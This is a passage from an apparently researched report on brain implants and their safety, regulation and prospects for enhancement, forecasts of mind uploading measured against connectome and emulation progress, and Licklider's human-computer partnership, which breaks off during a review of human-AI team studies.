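### How long implants last, and what goes wrong

Needle arrays can fail early, and nobody can yet predict which ones will. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues report that some patients' signals deteriorated within the first year and that some arrays became unusable within three years. Others worked for four years or longer, and one patient was still taking part after 8.5 years. T15's arrays are among the good ones, with more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each still detecting firing neurons after 19 months.

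A decoder also has to handle signals that drift from day to day. T15's software retrains itself in the background while he talks, but a simpler system can work without retraining. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* reports that a patient with electrodes on the brain's surface gave six spoken-style commands for three months without recalibration, with a median accuracy of about 91 percent. Six commands can run some household devices but are too few for a conversation.

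The most complete safety data come from BrainGate, the American research consortium whose trial included T15. In 2023 it reported on 14 patients with a combined 12,203 days of implant use, or about 33 years. There were 68 adverse events related to the device. Six were serious, or one every five or six years of use. The most common problem was irritated skin around the metal connector that passes through the scalp. No patient had an infection inside the skull, and none needed the device removed for safety reasons.

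Newer implants without a connector should avoid much of that irritation, but they can have other faults. In the weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation, some of the Neuralink threads slipped out of his brain and his cursor control got worse. The company recovered the lost speed by changing its software. Founded's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink brain implant trial expands to 21 people* reports the company's statement that it had seen no serious side effects linked to the implant. Most of those 21 people had been implanted for less than a year, so the statement is weak evidence about long-term effects.

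Other groups publish much less. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues found that papers rarely report adverse events, when an implant was removed or why a patient left, and they had to reconstruct some departures from news stories. Patients left because funding ended, the lead researcher moved, the equipment failed or they no longer wanted to continue. Unreported failures would make the published record look better than patients' actual experience.

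Even T15's successful system is awkward to live with. A carer has to connect wires to his head and start four computers on a trolley, which takes about 20 minutes a day, and he can't use it outside his home.

### What regulators had allowed by December 2026

China was the first country to approve an implanted BCI that decodes movement. In March 2026 its medical regulator cleared NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, only for people paralysed by spinal cord injuries in the neck. Electrodes resting on the membrane around the brain detect that the patient is trying to grasp something, and an air-powered glove closes the hand, restoring a function the patient had lost.

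The FDA had not approved any such implant for sale in the United States. A company needs an FDA exemption to put an unapproved device into people. It usually starts with a small feasibility study, then runs a larger "pivotal" trial to gather evidence for approval. Paradromics, a Texas company whose implant decodes speech, has permission for a feasibility study.

Neuralink has got further. The FDA turned down its first request for a human trial in 2022, partly over battery safety. On 25 November 2026, after more than 30 people had received the implant, the company announced that the FDA had approved LINK, a pivotal trial open to people with ALS. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the approval lets Neuralink run a trial but not sell the device. A successful trial would not automatically lead to approval for sale. Neuralink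 did not say how many patients LINK would enrol or when it would end.

Wearable BCIs, which can be taken off if they fail, have had an easier path than implants. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) notes that in April 2021 the FDA authorised a headset that helps stroke patients regain the use of an arm and hand.

### How much of this is enhancement

None of the implants in the table of users counts as enhancement. GAO states that only people with medical needs use neural implants, and Patrick-Krueger and colleagues attributed every patient condition they knew of to an injury, a stroke or a degenerative disease.

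At least one healthy person has had electrodes put in his brain. Philip Kennedy, the neurologist who invented the glass-cone electrode, could not get permission to continue his research in the United States, so in 2014 he paid a surgeon in Belize to implant him. He temporarily lost his speech after the operation, and within months most of the hardware had to come out because the wound would not close. Kennedy wanted to record a healthy brain producing speech, not to gain a new ability, so his case doesn't count as enhancement either.

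Neuralink's cursor is the best candidate for performance beyond the healthy range. Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, usually by asking people to click on highlighted squares in a grid. A correct click is worth more bits when the grid has more squares. On a grid of 196 squares, each is worth about 7.6 bits, so T15's score of 2.9 bits per second means roughly one correct click every 2.6 seconds. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's claim that able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10 and that several of its patients have scored higher, including one who passed 10 in his first week.

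If that is right, a few paralysed people can point at things on a screen about as fast as anyone else. That is a superb result for a restorative device, but weak evidence that implants can do more than restore function. The company compared its best patients with typical mouse users, not with the best ones. Scores also depend on the grid. With the same implant, T15 scored only 1.67 on a grid of 36 larger squares. Showing that an implant beats a mouse would require testing both on the same grid, with practised users of each. Even then, the result would not count as enhancement, because the patients would have a medical need.

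### Why healthy people don't have implants

Healthy Americans aren't allowed to buy a decoding implant, which is enough to explain why none has. Every American trial of these implants requires a serious disability, and until the FDA approves a device, nobody can get one outside a trial. Healthy people are excluded because regulators weigh the risk to a patient against the benefit, and a healthy volunteer has little to gain. GAO adds that, according to some ethicists, judging an enhancement would mean deciding how much the extra ability is worth, which the FDA's existing review was not designed to do.

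Brain stimulators provide a rough test of how much regulation keeps healthy people from getting implants. American regulators approved the first one for tremor in 1997, and doctors there may legally use an approved device for other purposes. Yet after almost thirty years and more than 200,000 operations, there is no market in stimulators for healthy people. So removing the legal barrier would not be enough by itself to create one, at least for a device that offers healthy people no clear benefit.

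Surgical risk deters healthy people from getting brain implants, but it can't be the only reason they don't get them. Every year millions of healthy people accept a small risk for a clear benefit when they have cosmetic operations, or laser surgery so they can stop wearing glasses. Brain surgery is more dangerous, and the risk continues after the operation. At BrainGate's rate, someone who kept an implant for thirty years could expect about five serious problems, although many of BrainGate's were related to the connector through the scalp. The risk should fall. The Debrief reports that Neuralink plans to push its threads through the brain's outer membrane without removing any of it. But the Stentrode can already be implanted without opening the skull, and its developers are also aiming at paralysed patients.

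Short device life matters more to healthy people than to sick people. Three or four good years would be worth a great deal to T15, who has a fatal disease, but a healthy 30-year-old might need ten replacements over a lifetime. The Stentrode has the opposite problem, because vein tissue grows around it and Patrick-Krueger and colleagues found no procedure for removing it. But durability is unlikely to be the main obstacle to healthy people getting implants, since cochlear implants last for decades and people with normal hearing still don't want them.

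The most convincing explanation is that healthy people can already communicate faster by speaking. T15's 56 words a minute is faster than the average person types on a phone, at 36, but that person can also dictate to the phone at about 160. GAO suggests that an implant for hands-free typing might let someone without paralysis work faster. On present figures, this would be true only of someone who had to write on a phone and couldn't speak aloud, which would be a weak reason to have brain surgery.

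Card and colleagues also compared brain control with eye control in the same person. On a grid of small squares, T15 scored 2.9 bits per second with the implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker. On larger squares he did better with the eye tracker, scoring 2.59 against 1.67 with the implant. He divided his own computer use accordingly, moving the cursor with the implant and generally choosing menu buttons by looking at them. An eye tracker sits under the screen and takes less than 30 seconds to set up. It can outperform an implant at some tasks even for a man who is almost completely paralysed, so a healthy person with a mouse has even less reason to want the implant.

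Faster electronics alone won't solve this, because today's decoders read commands on their way to the muscles, and a healthy person's muscles already carry out those commands very well. An implant could still save some effort. T15 got faster when he stopped producing sound, and a healthy user might value writing silently with both hands full. But a device that read the same commands would have to be faster than speech and typing to give a healthy user a new ability, and a wristband or a microphone can pick up many of those commands after they leave the brain.

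Public reluctance could limit a market for enhancement implants, but it can't be the reason there isn't one. In 2021, the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Seventy-eight percent said they would not want one, and 56 percent thought widespread use would be bad for society, though 77 percent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move. But 20 percent said they would want the enhancing chip for themselves, which is about 50 million adults in the United States alone. Many of them would surely back out when a surgeon explained the operation. Even if 99 in 100 did, the remaining half a million would be several thousand times the number of people who have ever had a decoding implant.

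The 20 percent of survey respondents who agreed to an implant were responding to a description of a working chip that would make their minds faster. No such chip exists. The implants in trials let people type, but more slowly than ordinary typing.

### Repair first, enhancement later?

Enthusiasts reply that nobody should expect healthy users yet, because patients have the most to gain and so come first. They expect enhancement to follow once the technology is safe and cheap. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* quotes Musk as saying that at some point implants "would not simply be correcting things that went wrong" but would greatly extend intelligence and the senses.

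GAO describes how this might happen. If regulators approve an implant for paralysis, some patients may start using it for purposes beyond their disability. If insurers pay for it, investors will invest more in the technology, and other implants will cost less to develop. Eventually people with no medical need may ask for one. Each step is plausible, and the first has begun in China. A technology following this path would have few or no healthy users at this stage, so their absence in 2026 is weak evidence about 2050.

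The older implants are the best check on the enthusiasts' argument, and they count against it. Cochlear implants have been on the American market for about forty years and brain stimulators for almost thirty. Both became safer, insurers covered them, and hundreds of thousands of people received them. Neither was later sold as an enhancement. Surgery, insurance and manufacturing had all developed as the argument requires, but the devices never did anything for healthy people that their bodies didn't already do better.

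Decoding implants have improved much faster, from 0.6 words a minute to 56 in twenty-six years, and might break the pattern. A few more doublings would take them past natural speech. But the gain came from replacing one method with another, and average speeds have been flat since researchers switched to decoding speech. These implants can't decode speech faster than the patient tries to talk. Going well beyond 160 words a minute would require an implant that reads what people mean before they put it into words, and no patient in these trials has had one.

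## Forecasts of mind uploading against measured progress in brain emulation

The brain implants in clinical trials pick up signals from at most a few thousand neurons. An upload would have to include nearly all of the about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, along with the connections between them. Forecasters have predicted dates for uploading, or for the computers it would need, since the 1980s.

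### Three steps from a brain to a running copy

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the methods that researchers now use on small animals. Building the copy takes three steps:

1. *Preserve and scan.* After the animal dies, chemicals fix the structure of its brain. A machine cuts the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each slice.
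2. *Reconstruct.* Software lines up the images, traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. People then correct the software's mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The result is a connectome.
3. *Simulate.* A program gives each neuron a rule for when to fire and each connection a strength, then runs the whole network, preferably in a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

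A connectome alone isn't enough to predict what the network will do. The program also needs data on whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, how strong it is, how readily each neuron fires, and how all of this changes as the animal learns. Much of that depends on molecules that electron microscopes barely show. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on a roundworm in which researchers activated neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

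Recordings from the living brain could supply some of the missing values, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempt covered about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain, and physical constraints make a whole-brain recording in any mammal unlikely for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a person would probably have to infer how most neurons behave from their appearance.

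Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed in 2008 that the brain has "scale separation", meaning that below some size the details can be replaced by a simpler description without changing what the brain does. Computers have this property, so a program can imitate an old games console by copying its bits without modelling the electrons in its chips. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation may be infeasible if the brain lacks this property, as turbulent water does. Most participants at their 2007 workshop put the necessary detail between a model of simple firing neurons and one that also tracks the chemistry inside each part of each cell.

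### What the forecasters dated

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the best-known description of uploading in *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage that The New Atlantis discusses, a robot surgeon models a conscious patient's brain a few neurons at a time. Once a program can predict exactly when those neurons will fire, the program replaces them, and the surgeon repeats the process until the skull is empty.

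Moravec predicted when computers would be powerful enough to match the brain but did not date the uploading operation itself. In *After Life*, an essay he wrote in 1989, he estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion instructions a second, 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer. Because the cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

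Both machines arrived on time or early, but neither ran a copy of a human brain. The Roadrunner supercomputer passed 1,000 trillion operations a second in May 2008, and consumer graphics cards passed 10 trillion in about 2017. Moravec's figure may have been too low, since the estimates Sandberg and Bostrom collected range from about 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second. A faster computer would not have helped, though, because nobody had a scanned human brain to run on it.

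According to TechSpot's *Digital immortality*, Ian Pearson, the head of futurology at British Telecom (BT), expected the wealthy to be able to download their minds by 2050 and the less well off by "2075 or 2080". In AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005), he too discussed processing power, calling Sony's new PlayStation 3 "one percent as powerful as a human brain".

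Three months later, Pearson gave a different date. The *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005) lists an "immortality chip", with people moving into cyberspace, as a wild card possible from 2075 at the earliest, 25 years after the rich were supposed to start uploading. Neild and Pearson also expected thought recognition to be an everyday way of operating computers by 2016–2020, which was wrong, and a "full direct brain link" in the 2020s, which could still happen.

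Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful than either. For each level of detail, they calculated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain in real time. They used two rates at which the price of computing might fall, a fast one based on supercomputers and a slow one based on ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Fast rate | Slow rate |
|---|---|---|
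| Simple firing neurons | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 2033 | 2068 |
| The same, plus small molecules | 2044 | 2087 |
| The same, plus proteins | 2048 | 2093 |
| Every molecule | 2111 | 2201 |

A $1 billion project could move the fast dates about 11 years earlier and the slow ones about 19. The rough conclusion was that if the electrical model is enough, human emulation "should be possible before mid-century", with emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

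This conclusion will be hard to score even in 2050 because it is conditional. If there is no emulation by then, a defender can say that the brain turned out to need more detail. But the 2019 date in the table can be checked now. It requires 10¹⁸ operations a second for $1 million. Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard benchmark, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million, so the fast rate was much too optimistic.

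The neuroscientist Henry Markram made the boldest forecast, at a conference in Oxford in July 2009. Fildes, in *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*, quotes him as saying of an artificial human brain that "we can do it in 10 years". Markram added that if the attempt succeeded, a hologram would come to give the talk. He ran the Blue Brain Project, which had begun in 2005 and had simulated parts of a rat's brain. New Atlas reports that he compared the work to cataloguing a patch of rainforest by counting the trees, describing their shapes and then finding the rules by which they connect. This method produces a typical brain rather than a copy of a particular one, so even complete success would not have uploaded anyone.

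The European Union backed Markram's ideas in 2013 by launching the Human Brain Project, which took over related goals and had roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. It produced useful tools and data, but it ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Blue Brain's best known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. Other groups have used large computers to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but those are feasibility tests with simplified neurons, far from the "detailed, functional" brain Markram promised.

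The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011, planned four stages, called avatars. People would control a robot body with their thoughts by 2020, move their brains into an artificial body by 2025, transfer their personalities to an artificial brain by 2035, and have hologram-like bodies by 2045. Smithsonian Magazine's *Building a Human Brain* reports that in 2012 Itskov thought the brain transplant could be done within ten years, slightly sooner than the initiative's 2025 target.

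| Stated | Forecast | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec: supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2010 | Hit, by his own measure of the brain |
| 1988 | Moravec: the same in a personal computer | 2030 | Open, though already met |
| 2005 | Pearson: uploading for the rich | 2050 | Open |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom: human emulation possible, if electrical models are enough | 2050 | Open |
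| 2009 | Markram: detailed artificial human brain | July 2019 | Miss; slippage ratio at least 1.7 |
| 2011 | Itskov: robot body under a person's mental control | 2020 | Unscorable |
| 2011 | Itskov: human brain in an artificial body | 2025 | Miss |
| 2011 | Itskov: personality in an artificial brain | 2035 | Open |
| 2011 | Itskov: hologram-like body | 2045 | Open |

Itskov's first stage can't be scored as right or wrong, because paralysed volunteers were moving robotic arms with implants by 2012, but nobody was using a whole robot body as their own by 2020. The first stage is the only one that doesn't require copying a brain or keeping it alive outside its body.

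Of the forecasts about simulating a human brain, only Markram's has come due, and one forecast is too few to calculate a hit rate. Progress in mapping and simulating smaller brains gives a better idea of whether the open forecasts are on track.

### Neurons mapped and brains simulated

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing individual synapses | Best simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, 1986 | Crawling and simple responses to the surroundings |
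| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, 2024 | Whole brain with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | Pieces of cortex with estimated wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | One cubic millimetre, with about 16,000 neurons | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

The maps also differ in quality. The human sample is a little under a millionth of a brain, and people had fully proofread only 104 of its 16,000 neurons. The mouse sample is about 0.2 percent of a brain. Software detected 523 million synapses in it, but people had checked only a small fraction of its neurons. The next mouse projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres.

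The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that an emulation need not follow soon after a map of the nervous system. Mapping its connectome took 15 years. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which wasn't enough, so they traced neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens, combining parts of five worms. Forty years later, nobody has emulated the animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but as its developers described it in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the body and not back. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm does include feedback from its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag, but a real worm also learns which smells mean food, seeks out its preferred temperature and sleeps.

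The worm's record may be too pessimistic a guide to brain emulation, for two reasons. First, very few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 worldwide are directly pursuing brain emulation. Second, the worm is hard to emulate. Most of its neurons are thought not to fire in the all-or-nothing spikes that standard models assume, it uses more than 300 signalling molecules (neuropeptides), and it bends as it moves, which makes individual neurons hard to follow. The fly could therefore be easier to emulate, even though it has over 400 times as many neurons. Researchers published a working model of the whole fly brain alongside its connectome in 2024, and the model predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

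The fly maps have kept improving. A 2025 connectome covers a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map that also traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea that the brain controls everything. This is a reason to doubt that scanning the brain alone would be enough for uploading.

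### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026, Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had used a fly's connectome to control a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later, the company published a longer and much more modest account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which lets readers tell what came from the fly and what the engineers added.

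| Part of the virtual fly | Source |
|---|---|
| Connections among about 140,000 neurons | Scan of one female fly's brain |
| Strength of each connection | Number of synapses in the scan |
| Whether it excites or inhibits | Inferred from the likely neurotransmitter |
| When a neuron fires | Standard formula: add up the inputs, leak some charge, fire at a threshold |
| Body with 87 joints | X-ray scan of another fly |
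| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| How strongly brain signals steer the body | Chosen by hand |

In Eon's demonstration, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and then eats. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and Eon used only a handful of them. The company compares this to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The fly also has a model of the visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Escape from an approaching threat works in the brain model but not yet in the body.

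The 91 percent is hard to interpret, and Eon's longer account neither repeats nor explains it. Futurism reports 95 percent for the earlier model, which had no body. Tests of that model included activating taste neurons and checking whether the right feeding neurons responded. Neither figure is the share of a fly's behavior that the copy reproduces.

Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that little can be concluded from a virtual fly that moves convincingly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes their preprint, in which a network based on a roundworm's connectome controlled a fly's body. With enough machine learning between brain and body, even the wrong animal's wiring can produce convincing movement. This criticism applies to the virtual fly's walking, which comes from trained controllers, but less to its feeding and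 grooming, where the signal passes from the correct sensory neurons to the correct command neurons through untrained wiring.

Eon's fly was not an upload by the standards of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Their milestone for an insect includes learning, and they suggested training the animal before the scan to see whether the copy remembers. Eon's model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones, so it has no memories to test. The company warned against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

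### From a fly to 86 billion neurons

A human brain has about 614,000 times as many neurons as a fly's (86 billion ÷ 140,000). A mouse brain has about 500 times as many as a fly's, an increase similar to the one researchers have already made in going from worm to fly.

From 1986 to 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete connectome grew 464-fold, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a complete mouse connectome would arrive in about 2063 and a human one in about 2107. This estimate is based on only two data points, so it's a rough guide at best. More money and better software could bring the dates forward. However, the dates are for maps, and the worm's map came at least forty years before an emulation.

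### What neuroscientists expect

The best evidence of expert opinion is a 28-question survey in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), conducted between August and October 2024. Replies came from 33 of the 273 people reached who had published on how the brain physically stores memories (12.1 percent), and from 279 of 3,830 who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference (7.3 percent). Of these 312 respondents, 230 finished the survey.

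About 70 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and their strengths. They were much less sure that anyone could copy a mind from those connections. The median respondent gave a 41 percent probability that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, but respondents disagreed widely, with answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent.

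Survey respondents then estimated the probability that an emulation reproducing an animal's long-term memory behaviour was possible in theory. The median estimate was 40 percent if researchers had only the preserved brain and recordings from other members of the species, and 62 percent if they had also recorded the same animal's cells while it was alive. Recording a person's whole brain looks out of reach, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to uploading.

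Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The median answers were:

| Species | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are much later than the enthusiasts'. The median respondent saw only a 10 percent chance of a human emulation by 2075, which is 25 years after Pearson's date and 40 years after Itskov's. The mouse and human medians are close to the dates from the doubling calculation, though that may be a coincidence. Respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years that skipped from 2095 to 2125, so the human date could easily be off by a decade or more.

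More than nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited this bias. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which is concerned with preserving people after death, but that interest would probably favour earlier dates, and the dates given are late.

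People closer to emulation research tend to be more hopeful. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists among its key findings that it may be possible to capture the brain of a fly, bee or small fish faithfully within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published by the Allen Institute, a brain research institute with a scientist who worked on that report, says human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Specialists know the methods better than the average neuroscientist does, but their forecasts can still be wrong, as Markram's was.

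### How much time AI could save

The survey closed in October 2024, and its respondents may not have allowed for how quickly AI would improve reconstruction. The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100, partly because software now does most of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion.

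Proofreading has been the most expensive part of mapping a brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, at least 95 percent of the total. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest AI methods make so many fewer errors that proofreading samples of about a cubic millimetre now costs roughly the same as imaging them. If that held for the whole brain, the mouse connectome would cost $400–600 million, 12 to 53 times less than Wellcome estimated. A government or a rich donor could pay for that now, so a mouse connectome well before 2063 is quite plausible.

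Cheaper proofreading would do much less to make a human connectome affordable, because the brain would still have to be imaged. A human scan would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data as a mouse scan. At Wellcome's prices, imaging alone would cost $400–840 billion, even if AI proofreading were free. Wellcome's plan for the mouse needed 20 electron microscopes running for five years. A human brain would need 10,000 microscopes running for 20 to 28 years.

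Expansion microscopy could make it cheaper to map the brain's wiring. Researchers swell the tissue until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and they can label particular proteins at the same time. Such systems have already imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, though not yet in enough detail to trace all the wiring. AI may speed up the development of these methods, as it does other research, but the tissue still has to be cut, stained and photographed.

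AI might help most with inferring how neurons behave from how they look, the problem that has held back emulation of the worm. A program could learn this from animals whose brains researchers had recorded and then mapped, and apply it to a brain that nobody had recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, flies and larval zebrafish, but data sets with both measurements from the same animal are still exceptionally rare. Collecting them requires experiments on living animals, so faster software alone won't bring the survey's dates forward by much.

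## Human-computer partnership without surgery

The earliest forecast of a close partnership between people and computers, which requires neither surgery nor a brain scan, has held up better than most forecasts of merging. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that "in not too many years" people and computers would be coupled so tightly that the pair would "think as no human brain has ever thought". The two would communicate through screens, pens, keyboards and perhaps speech.

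### What the person and the computer would each do

Licklider got the idea partly from studying himself. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during his working hours, though he admitted that one person was a tiny sample. He found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs that he understood at once when they were finished.

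Licklider gave the computer the clerical work. It would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and answer questions. The person would set the goals, come up with the hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations for which the program had no routine. The computer would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but Licklider expected it to play a clearly secondary role in both.

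In 1960, people had to work out a whole problem before a computer could help with it. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way, who would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and receive 20 feet of paper covered in numbers the following week. He wanted a computer that helped people find the right question and responded quickly enough to keep up with their thinking.

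He listed five obstacles:

1. *Speed and cost.* A large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve one person at a time, so many users would have to share it.
2. *Memory.* Storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at 1960 prices, billions of dollars.
3. *Retrieval.* The computer had to find information by name or by pattern, without searching through everything in order.
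4. *Language.* People give each other goals, but a computer needed instructions for every step. Licklider thought the gap between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle.
5. *Input and output.* Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter. He wanted a surface on which the person and the computer could both write and draw, a wall display for teams, and possibly speech.

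Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left "say, five years" to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". On those figures, the partnership would end between 1975 and 2465. Almost any outcome would fit that range, so the only part of the forecast worth testing is the order of events, with people working with computers for a long time before computers think alone.

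### How the forecast turned out

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership developed | About 1965 | A few researchers had it; common from the 1980s | Unscorable |
| Computer recognises 2,000 spoken words | About 1965 | Mid-1980s | Miss; slippage ratio about 5 |
| Network of shared computers | 1970–1975 | ARPANET, from 1969 | Hit |
| The same centres replace libraries | 1970–1975 | Citation searches by 1975; full texts mostly from the 1990s | Miss; ratio above 2 |
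| Machines alone solve military problems (Air Force group) | 1980 | Not by then | Miss |
| Computers will not store all scientific papers | None | They store nearly all of them | Miss |
| Company presidents will leave computers to specialists | None | Most now carry one | Miss |

The first forecast can't be scored because Licklider didn't say how many people had to be working this way. By 1965 researchers at a few universities could type a command and get an answer within seconds, and an engineer at MIT could draw on a screen with a program called Sketchpad, but almost nobody else could do either.

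Time-sharing eased the first obstacle by letting many users take turns on one computer so quickly that none noticed. Personal computers then removed it, since a machine cheap enough for one person can sit idle. Web search made retrieval easy for most purposes, and smartphones let people do it anywhere. Language took longest, as people could not give an AI assistant a goal in ordinary English and leave it to work out the steps until the 2020s, about sixty years after Licklider described the problem.

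Licklider's forecast for speech recognition was the least accurate of his forecasts with dates. By 1960, many in the field expected to achieve it within five years. Two or three years earlier, the field had expected to need ten or fifteen, which turned out to be closer. Licklider also reported a feeling among researchers that programs might recognise speech without much knowledge of how speech works. They were right about this, since the successful programs learned mainly from statistics on recorded speech.

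The two undated forecasts that proved wrong were both too pessimistic about computers. So was his view that computers would remain second-best at diagnosis, which recent medical studies contradict.

### Why it did better than forecasts that needed surgery

All five of Licklider's obstacles were problems in computing, the only field where Albright's judges found that most of the 1967 forecasts had come true. Screens and keyboards rely on eyes and hands that already work, so their makers don't have to wait for regulatory approval or worry about scar tissue, and they can replace a bad keyboard with a better one the next year.

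Partly successful systems were also useful. A slow terminal in 1965 saved a scientist hours of plotting, and demand for such terminals helped pay for faster ones. Healthy people don't buy implants that do only a tenth of what they want, so there is no similar demand to fund better implants.

In 1962 Licklider went to run the computing office at the agency now called DARPA, where he helped his own forecast come true by funding time-sharing. Funding can't fully explain the forecast's success, since DARPA also funded the million-neuron implant that never appeared.

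His forecast was also fairly easy to meet, since "very close coupling" could describe anyone who spends the day at a spreadsheet. It is harder to show that a person and a computer do a task better together than either would alone.

### Chess teams

Chess players were among the first to try partnering with computers in public. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but that this match ended 3–3. The computers had removed his advantage in calculating tactics.

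In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to people, computers and any combination of the two. Grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs running three computers won. Kasparov credited their skill in testing the programs' analysis and checking one program against another. He concluded that weak players with a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used a computer badly.

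Teams of people and computers kept their advantage in chess for some years. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle chess tournament, such teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42. These totals don't show how much the people contributed, because the teams may have had better hardware or more entries.

Since then, programs have kept improving while people have not. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs for days over a single move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. This leaves a person who understands the game better than the program almost no way to show it. If machines overtook the best human players in 1997, people could still clearly improve on the machine's play for perhaps ten to twenty years afterward. That fits the order of events Licklider expected, though chess has fixed rules and programs can practise it against themselves without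 limit.

### Does the pair beat its better half?

Researchers who study human-AI teams call it augmentation when people do better with AI than without it, and synergy when the pair does better than either alone. A human-AI pair must show synergy to count as a partnership.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The review used Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, to put accuracy, error and quality on one scale. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

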